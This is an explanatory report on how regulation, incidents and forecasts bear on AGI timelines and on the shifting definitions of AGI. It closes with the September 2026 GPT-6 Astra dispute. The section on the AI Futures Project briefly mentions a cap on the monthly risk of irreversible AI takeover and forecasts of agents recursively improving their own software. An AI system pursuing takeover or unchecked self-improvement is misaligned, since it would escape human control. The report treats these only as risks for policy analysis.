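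In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator that knows less than the company it regulates. Both learn about a technology's dangers as the company scales it up and as time passes. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on how much the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. A government with such a cap would have less need for sudden bans. But Koh and Sanguanmoo measure success by benefits to society, so their result does not imply that a cap would bring AGI sooner than no rule would.

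### Whether a backlash would last

Self-driving cars offer an earlier example of light regulation followed by a serious accident. Arizona welcomed Uber's test cars in 2016 after California revoked their registrations. In March 2018, one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The governor barred Uber from testing in the state, and the company kept its self-driving cars off public roads everywhere for nine months. But the accident set back self-driving cars as a whole much less than it set back Uber. Its rival Waymo opened a paid service near Phoenix that December.

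The American response to the 2026 incidents was milder. More than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition asking the government to support a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for one in September, and Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, according to Garekar. Trump called the executives' concerns "a hoax" and said the country needed only a strong and smart president. Later that month Trump signed a voluntary accord. Congress had passed no lasting restriction on frontier training by December 1.

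Investors did not abandon the companies either. In mid-November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days from its stock market debut, according to Bloomberg.

All this weakens the argument that incidents lead to long government-imposed stops, but the July incidents involved only computer break-ins. A disaster that killed people could provoke a much harsher response. The June suspension of two Anthropic models already showed that the government can act suddenly. Voters were also turning against AI and data centres before the midterm elections, according to Garekar.

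A long American stop would give foreign developers time to catch up. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Kimi K3's five-month lag fits the first estimate, but nobody can check the second unless the leader stops.

If those figures are right, foreign competition would do little to shorten the delay from a six-month stop, because no Chinese developer would have caught up by the time American companies resumed. AGI would arrive up to six months later. If American companies never resumed, frontier AI would not advance for about a year. It would then advance at the pace of Chinese developers, which could be slower than the American pace because they have far fewer chips.

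## Estimates of how far regulation moves the date

Many people have published a date for AGI, but few have estimated how much regulation would change it. Those who tried have estimated the chance that regulation pushes AGI past a fixed year, compared the expected date with and without a restriction, or modeled how AI research responds to a rule. None of them estimated the effect of repealing a law now in force. Because these estimates mostly concern new restrictions, they are a better guide to how much regulation could delay AGI than to how much deregulation could bring it closer.

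### The chance of missing a deadline

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave an early estimate for an essay contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They asked whether, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and would already be doing so at scale. Because this includes physical work, it requires cheap robots as well as capable models. They split the forecast into ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the conditions it depended on had been met. They gave a 70% probability to the condition that regulation would not derail progress.

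They expected regulation to become much more likely as AGI comes within reach. If computers can think and talk and are quickly getting cheaper, people will fear for their jobs and governments will see a threat to national security. The other 30% is therefore the chance that regulation delays AGI past 2043 if the technology is otherwise on course. They gave a separate 10% to delays that AI itself causes, for example if an advanced system warns people to slow down.

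Multiplying the ten probabilities gives their forecast:

$$0.60 \times 0.40 \times 0.16 \times 0.60 \times 0.46 \times \mathbf{0.70} \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.4\%$$

The number in bold is the estimated chance that regulation does not interfere. If it were 100%, the product would rise to 0.57%. That is a 43% relative increase in the chance of AGI by 2043, but a gain of less than a fifth of a percentage point. The cost of running the AI matters far more in this forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 16% chance that it would fall far enough, and if that were certain, the product would rise to 2.5%.

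The same regulatory risk matters more to someone who expects the technology to be ready by 2043. The contest's judges estimated the chance of AGI by that year at about 10% to 45%. If the judge at 45% had assumed a 30% chance that regulation would derail AGI, removing that risk would raise the estimate to 64%.

The 70% is a personal judgement, and it can't be converted into months of delay. A law that delayed AGI from 2042 to 2044 would count as a derailment, but one that delayed it from 2030 to 2040 would not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low forecast, though they defend theirs as fair.

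### Dates with and without restraint

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI on 16 May 2030 if three AI labs constrained capabilities before 2026, and on 15 April 2028 if they did not (*3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*). This 25-month difference is far larger than any speedup from deregulation calculated so far.

Only 15 people took part, and the question was about voluntary restraint by companies, which may be looser or stricter than a law. The labs did not meet the condition, so Metaculus annulled the forecast for 2030, and nobody will find out whether it was right. Forecasters who thought restraint unlikely also had little reason to spend time on that half of the question.

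A bigger problem would remain even with 15,000 forecasters. The two dates describe two sets of possible futures, which may differ in more than the labs' restraint, because whatever leads labs to hold back may also affect when AGI arrives.

A forecaster can correctly expect AGI to arrive later if labs promise to hold back, even when the promise itself delays nothing. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, progress is fast in 50 and AGI arrives in 2027, while progress is slow in the other 50 and AGI arrives in 2032. The promise has no effect on these dates, but labs make it more readily when progress is slow, because they then give up less. They make it in 5 of the fast futures and 20 of the slow ones. The average date of AGI is therefore 2031 in the 25 futures with a promise and 2029 in the 75 without one, and a perfectly accurate forecaster would report that two-year gap.

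The error can also go the other way. Suppose labs hold back mostly when fast progress frightens them, in 20 of the fast futures and 5 of the slow ones, and that holding back delays AGI by two years. The average date is then 2030 both with and without restraint, so the forecaster would report no gap despite the two-year delay.

Both cases follow from one equation. Let $T_1$ be the date of AGI if labs hold back and $T_0$ the date if they don't, and let $R$ be 1 in futures where they do hold back and 0 elsewhere. Then

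$$E[T_1 \mid R{=}1] - E[T_0 \mid R{=}0] = \underbrace{E[T_1 - T_0 \mid R{=}1]}_{\text{delay from restraint}} + \underbrace{E[T_0 \mid R{=}1] - E[T_0 \mid R{=}0]}_{\text{difference that existed anyway}}$$

The Metaculus forecast gives only the left-hand side of the equation. The two terms on the right are zero and plus two years in the first example, and plus two and minus two years in the second. The 25 months could therefore overestimate or underestimate the delay, and there is no way to tell which from the forecast alone.

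This limits Sarma and colleagues' advice that officials ask for conditional forecasts. An official choosing whether to sign a bill needs the first term on the right. One remedy is to ask about a restriction that passes or fails for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a bill that fails by one vote because a senator is ill. Progress in AI should then be about the same whether or not the bill passes, so the second term should be close to zero. Another remedy is to specify the state of the technology in the question, such as the best model's score on the day the law takes effect.

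### Forecasts for particular policies

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on policies for reducing AI risk. The institute, a nonprofit, had just called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, and typically five or six of them answered each question.

One policy would restrict APIs, the interfaces through which other programs send requests to an AI model. An agent built on a language model could use the API to improve the software that directs it, then use the improved software to make further improvements. The median forecast was a 90% chance of such self-improvement without API restrictions and 67% with them. It fell to 60% if the United States also banned the open release of its most powerful language models.

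These figures can be turned into a rough change of pace. If the event is equally likely in every month, its chance of happening within $t$ months is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the monthly rate. The ratio of the rates with and without API restrictions is then

$$\frac{\ln(1 - 0.67)}{\ln(1 - 0.90)} = \frac{-1.109}{-2.303} \approx 0.48$$

whatever the deadline. The forecasters were in effect predicting that the restriction would halve the rate and double the average wait. That is a large effect, but on an event well short of AGI. An agent could keep improving the software around a model and still gain little if the model itself stayed the same.

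The workshop's record on policy is mixed at best. Participants gave a 15% chance that companies would have to report large training runs by 2026, and President Biden's executive order imposed a similar requirement within months. One surprise doesn't discredit the other forecasts, but it suggests that five or six informed people can badly misjudge what a government will do. Metaculus itself describes the workshop's numbers as having "low to moderate resilience".

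Participants also thought incidents would make regulation more likely, putting the chance of American limits on training compute by 2025 at 10%, or 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first. A catastrophe counted as moderate if it drew a public statement of concern from a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes how accidents, public backlash, regulation and deliberate slowdown affect one another, but it doesn't estimate the delay.

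If AI incidents lead to regulation, a simple comparison of forecast AGI dates under strict and loose rules would probably understate how much strict rules delay AGI. Faster progress probably means more incidents, so strict rules would be most common in futures where AGI was already close.

### What experts have been asked

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular survey on these questions, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first results. The panel included 339 experts, about 1,400 members of the public, and 60 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute sends the panel new questions in waves and asks for numerical forecasts and the reasons for them.

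The eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), mentions this question but omits the answers. It does report that the median expert, using a demanding definition of AGI, expects it in 2050 if it arrives this century. A ranking of factors would show how many experts think regulation matters. To learn how far it moves the date, the institute would also have to ask how the 2050 forecast would change if a government passed or repealed a given law.

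Even then, other differences between answers could easily hide a small effect. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Panelists have also misjudged the pace over much shorter periods. In the eighth wave, the institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that experts expected over about eight months had already happened, so their forecasts are unlikely to show a two-month delay.

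The wording of survey questions can also make forecasts misleading. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question about three scenarios for AI progress. The institute asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose the "rapid" scenario, then reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, but expects panelists to agree in 2030 about what has happened, should think the most likely share is close to zero. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the error did not affect its main findings. The AGI question in the eighth wave does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists, so the answer depends partly on how future panelists will use the term.

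LEAP repeats its questions, so it could in principle detect a change in forecasts after a new policy. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts who answered both times raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8. During those months, Trump published his Action Plan and ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, and California's SB 53 took effect. But developers also released much better models, and the survey can't separate the models' effect from the policies' effect.

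At least one expert has credited the US government with bringing AI forward. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists when computers capable of subjective experience might exist. Among the considerations behind the answers, they list US federal government actions "that have shortened timelines", but they don't give an estimate in months. By default, a listed consideration is one that at least one participant mentioned.

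The timing makes the remark hard to read as evidence for deregulation. Caviola and Saad ran the survey in February and March 2025, within ten weeks of Trump's inauguration. He had already revoked Biden's reporting order, but his measures to speed up data centre permits came in July. The participant may have been thinking of what the revocation implied about future policy, or of something other than regulation. Other participants said regulation could slow AI development, but they were forecasting conscious machines. The obstacle they mentioned most often, by far, was a catastrophe happening first.

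### Modelling strict rules

The most detailed work concerns rules much stricter than any now in force. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes several ways for the American government to slow frontier development and models two of them. The project wants a slowdown because it thinks the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control is high. It calls its proposals tentative and says it put them together in "the better part of a week".

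One proposal would require AI developers to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to deter companies from passing off capability research as safety research, since a company that did so would fund the work alone and give every competitor the results. The project assumes that safety research would still improve capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research, for an effective total of 10%.

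In the model, the rule starts when AI reaches a milestone called Automated Coder. AI Futures Project defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The rule therefore couldn't delay any version of AGI that arrives before then.

The growth rates used earlier give a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a developer normally spends half its compute on capabilities, as Gan assumes, and a rule cuts that share to $s$ percent. If compute then keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms threefold, the delay in years is

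$$\frac{\ln(50/s)}{\ln 15}$$

If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, the denominator becomes $\ln 5$ and the delay is longer.

| Share of compute left for capabilities | Delay if algorithms improve as before | Delay if algorithms depend entirely on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10%, as in the AI Futures proposal | 7 months | 12 months |
| 5%, if safety research adds nothing to capabilities | 10 months | 17 months |

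These are not the project's own results, which come from a more elaborate model. The table treats the rule as a one-time loss of compute at today's growth rates, but the project applies it at a stage when AI systems write all the software, and the delay could be longer then. In one of the project's examples, getting from Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months at full speed. If a fivefold cut in compute halved the speed of research, it would take 36 months.

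The other proposal the project modelled limits which AI systems can help with AI research, and does not restrict compute. For this work, developers could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. At a growth rate of 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a nine-month-old model would be about 11 points behind the newest one.

How much the rule delays progress depends on how much AI speeds up research. If the newest model speeds up research by 10% and a nine-month-old model by 5%, the rule slows research by less than 5%. If the newest model makes research four times as fast and the older one twice as fast, the rule halves its speed. The project expects progress under this rule to be faster at first than under the limits on compute, and slower later. It adds that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should find the rule easy to accept, because they would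 expect it to change little.

The project also suggests that the government could order a temporary pause, or eventually cap each company's risk instead of its speed. Its example cap is a 1% chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months, which is close to the 18 months that development takes at full speed. The 1% is rounded, so the match may be accidental. But the cap would not delay AGI if companies found a way to stay under it without slowing down.

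Because Chinese developers would eventually catch up, the project estimates that rules in the United States alone could add a delay of "at most a year or so". An agreement that included China could add years, perhaps decades. The project's earlier plan, *AI 2040*, is based on such an agreement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, until 2040. Dario Amodei's goal is an extra year or two, and his company, Anthropic, is one of those that would have to slow down.

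The baseline for these estimates is unstable. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This change, made over about three months, is larger than the delay the project thinks American rules could cause.

### Why repeal cannot save as much as strict rules can cost

If a law delays AGI by a week, repealing it saves only a week, even if a stricter law would have caused a much longer delay. In the earlier estimates, the AI laws now in force delay AGI by days or weeks, and even much faster growth in compute, made possible by looser rules on electricity and construction, brings it only about two months closer.

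If AGI is 2.55 years away, deregulation can bring it forward by at most 2.55 years, while a ban can last any length of time. Estimates of the effect of "regulation" are therefore easy to misuse. Even if the 25 months in the Metaculus forecast were entirely causal, they would measure the delay from adding a restraint that labs had not adopted, not the time a government could save by repealing SB 53.

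Deregulation could save more time if it prevented a strict rule that would otherwise have passed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of derailment at 30%. If a derailment meant a three-year delay, a policy that removed the whole risk would bring AGI forward by almost 11 months on average. But no policy could remove the whole risk, because a later Congress could undo it, and looser rules might make the incidents that provoke strict ones more likely.

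An average of this kind can also be misleading. Forecasters on Metaculus give a 5% chance that the United States and China will sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. If such a treaty would delay AGI by ten years, that 5% chance makes the average date six months later, a larger effect than that of all present AI laws combined. Yet there is a 95% chance of no treaty, and so of no delay from one. The possible treaty therefore has almost no effect on the most likely date of AGI, though it still matters to someone weighing the benefits and dangers of an earlier date.

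Repealing a strict rule is different, because developers may have been stockpiling the means to catch up. Suppose a government bans work on more capable models for two years, but companies keep buying chips to serve their customers. When the ban ends they have 25 times as much compute as when it began, and they lack only the ninefold gain from algorithms that two years of research would have brought. At the usual growth rates, making that up takes

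$$\frac{\ln 9}{\ln 15} \approx 0.81 \text{ years}$$

so a two-year ban delays AGI by about ten months, plus the time needed to train the first new models. If it had lasted indefinitely, repealing it could bring AGI forward by many years. The AI Futures Project worries about this in international agreements, where a large stock of idle chips could set off very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Its *AI 2040* plan therefore includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

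## What AGI has been taken to mean and why the meaning shifts

Each forecast in the previous section used its own threshold for AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, while the AI Futures Project measured delays from the point when AI takes over programming. Nobody has the authority to say which threshold is right. Some definitions are based on how many tasks a machine can do, some on how many workers it could replace, and others on how efficiently it learns something new, so the same system can meet one definition and fail another.

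### The first definitions

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, first used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote his definition: systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any operation that needs it. The paper soon fell into obscurity, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

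In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same phrase without knowing about Gubrud. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who wanted a title for a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problem, unlike the single-purpose programs of the time. The book defined AGI as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied, complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Kahn objects that this leaves open what degree is reasonable and which problems count. The definition also doesn't require human-level performance, so a machine could meet it while doing most things worse than a person. That helps explain why Musser can write, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

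The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably, as jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* recounts. This test produces a percentage, but someone still has to decide what percentage is enough.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without using people as the standard. They boiled down informal definitions by psychologists and other experts to one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula:

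$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen.

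Suppose only three environments exist: a guessing game that takes 2 bits to describe, a maze that takes 3, and chess, which takes 5. (Real descriptions are much longer.) Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A perfect chess program that earns nothing in the other two scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A mediocre learner that earns half the reward in the guessing game and the maze, but nothing at chess, scores about 0.19, six times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it could do nothing but play chess.

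No one can calculate a real system's score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score from a random sample of environments. They don't know how people would score, and suspect they might not do especially well, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. The formula therefore ranks machines but sets no threshold for AGI. Legg later adopted human performance as the reference point.

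### Work as the measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Nilsson's test but is stricter about quality, since the systems must outperform people. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes it to mean that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that AI could pass such a test without general intelligence. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* he imagines companies replacing every job one at a time, each with its own specialised system. That would transform the economy, but none of the systems would be general. The charter's threshold could also shift without anyone revising it. Work that machines do cheaply loses much of its market value, so the most valuable work left will tend to be whatever machines still do badly.

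### People as the measure

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed levels of AGI that separate how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them. According to Todd, a "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile, and an AGI at the highest level outperforms everyone. The comparison with skilled adults matters because an employer looking for an accountant chooses among people with accounting skills. The researchers thought most earlier ideas of AGI corresponded to the competent level, and placed the chatbots of the time one level below it, at "emerging".

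*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed test. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a well-supported theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points and is measured with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. An AI that scores the full 100 points counts as AGI.

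| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one reasonable choice among several. If memory storage counted for 30% instead of 10%, GPT-5 would score 44%, and if it counted for nothing, 63%. They also warn that a total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

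In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again including Legg, listed ten faculties, among them attention, social cognition and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They proposed comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. According to Kahn, they suggested that AGI must reach at least the sample's median in all ten.

If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard by being above the median in all of them. People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so the real share is higher, but most people in the sample would still fail. "Human level" thus refers to the median skilled worker in one scheme, a well-educated adult in another, and an unusually well-rounded person in a third.

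### Learning as the measure

The researcher François Chollet thinks that tests of skill don't measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practised. If two students get the same exam result, but one practised on ten problems and the other on ten thousand, the first has shown more intelligence by this measure. A language model trained on most of the internet is more like the second student. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, agrees. He tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people, and would learn and reason better from far less text.

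Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are puzzles that people find easy and that developers can't easily train models for. The first two versions showed a few examples of a hidden rule, which the test-taker had to work out and apply. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses interactive games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal and reach it in few moves.

### Where the systems of 2026 stand

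| Definition | What it measures | Result for systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Replacing human intelligence in almost any operation | No agreed test |
| Goertzel, 2007 | Solving varied and unforeseen problems | No agreed test |
| Nilsson's employment test | Share of jobs done acceptably | No overall figure, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees in November |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Impossible to calculate |
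| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Clearly not reached in early 2026, according to Todd |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Percentile among skilled adults | "Emerging" in the 2025 update |
| Chollet | Efficiency of learning | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Latest example is GPT-5, at 57% |
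| Burnell and colleagues | Percentile in ten faculties | Only hypothetical profiles |

There are no measured results for the newest models under most of these definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues still used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as their examples on the scheme's website in August 2026. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. In early 2026 he listed things that almost anyone could do better than the best systems, such as managing a project for more than a few days or dealing with someone trying to cheat them. Better models have come out since, so parts of that list may be out of date.

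Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how the definition chosen determines whether a system counts as AGI. He tested the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under DeepMind's levels, the psychological test battery or Chollet's approach, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions by himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise doesn't settle the status of newer models. But he is right that DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet are estimating three different quantities, rather than the same quantity with different degrees of error.

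### Machines that pass the test without being general

The meaning shifts partly because machines keep passing tests without having the ability the tests were supposed to reveal. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge could not tell its side of a written conversation from a person's. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a Turing test at a live competition. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its odd English and gaps in knowledge. Outside conversation it had almost no human abilities, so researchers concluded that the test was too weak.

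Chess had a similar history. Many people once thought a machine would need real intelligence to beat the best players, but Deep Blue did it largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves. In 2007 Legg and Hutter predicted that the concept of intelligence would keep changing as technology advanced.

### Contracts that depend on the word

AGI also became a legal term with large financial consequences. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would reportedly decide when a system counted as AGI. Microsoft therefore stood to gain from a late declaration, because an early one would have limited its rights.

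Microsoft later agreed to invest another $10 billion. Its 2023 contract with OpenAI defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to a 2024 report by The Information that Kahn cites. OpenAI was far from that threshold. It reportedly told investors that it had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and used up $8 billion in cash.

A profit test is easier to check than a test of intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Marcus points out that the iPhone would have passed it long ago. A very general system could also fail it if competitors drove down its price.

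In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. This took the decision away from OpenAI's board, but the payments still depended on what counted as AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again so that the payments no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI's president was therefore not trying to end the payments when he spoke of AGI that September.

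### Claiming AGI or dropping the word

Companies can gain from saying that AGI is close even without such a contract. In March 2023 Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that called GPT-4 an early but incomplete version of AGI. Microsoft had just invested in OpenAI and was building GPT-4 into its products. Critics accused the researchers of hype, and even OpenAI's Sam Altman called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited".

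A company can also gain by dropping the word, because outsiders then find it harder to hold the company to a target. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term. Around the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI "has become a very sloppy term". Together, the two statements let OpenAI raise money on the promise of AGI without committing itself to a test. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also avoids the term, which he finds too religious and too much like science fiction, and prefers "powerful AI".

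### New words for old goals

A new term can change what an older one seems to mean. In the same January 2025 post, Altman said that OpenAI was turning to superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any person. The White House has since adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good at anything. He and Peter Norvig therefore argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

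A forecaster who uses "AGI" to mean superintelligence will give a later date than one who means something less capable. People can also confuse the two meanings in a single debate, when one side points to what current models can do and the other to what a superintelligence would do.

### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, declared the start of the "AGI era", according to TechSpot (2026), but he was more tentative about whether the model itself was AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results but did not use the term "AGI", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs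 are coming* (2026).

The most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, where no frontier model had scored above 1% in March. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has now published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it remembers between moves. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models, and the 99.9% came from one that used OpenAI's own memory-management features. Live Science reports that Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average.

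Which score is more informative about AGI depends on what one is testing. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and the parts are becoming hard to separate. They concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They say developers use a large working memory to make up for a model's inability to form lasting memories, which can create an illusion of generality. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what OpenAI's complete system could do in these games, while the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other models.

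Neither score establishes AGI. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra the best model it had tested but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When the foundation launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most work. Astra forgot what it had learned when a run ended, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

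Astra did less well on other tests. On the overall index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it scored no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it fell in the ranking on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, criticised OpenAI for changing several published figures after the launch. They suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small changes until the score is as high as possible.

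On September 6 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without Brockman's hedge. He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang credited Astra and added that 400,000 more graphics processors would come online next. The Next Web notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and would earn money from those processors.

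Huang gave no definition this time. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already reached AGI, but he was using Fridman's unusual test, which was whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang added that the company wouldn't have to keep that value: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." In the same conversation he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, so he was applying the term AGI to systems that he thought could not do what he had done.

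Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly did, which is a reason to want better evidence but doesn't make his claim false.

Marcus's own test is a difficult list of ten tasks that he made with Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a concrete version of the standard of a well-educated adult, but most well-educated adults could manage the first two tasks and not the screenplay.

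Roytburg also looked at how investors reacted. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave rose 15%, while Nvidia's fell 2%. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks share prices are a poor guide because many other things affect them. He would look at real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. They had risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little to that rise. So investors apparently didn't expect Astra to cause an economic explosion. That is weak evidence about whether Astra matches human cognition, since a machine could do so and still be too expensive or unreliable to transform the economy soon.

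### Is the bar rising or falling?

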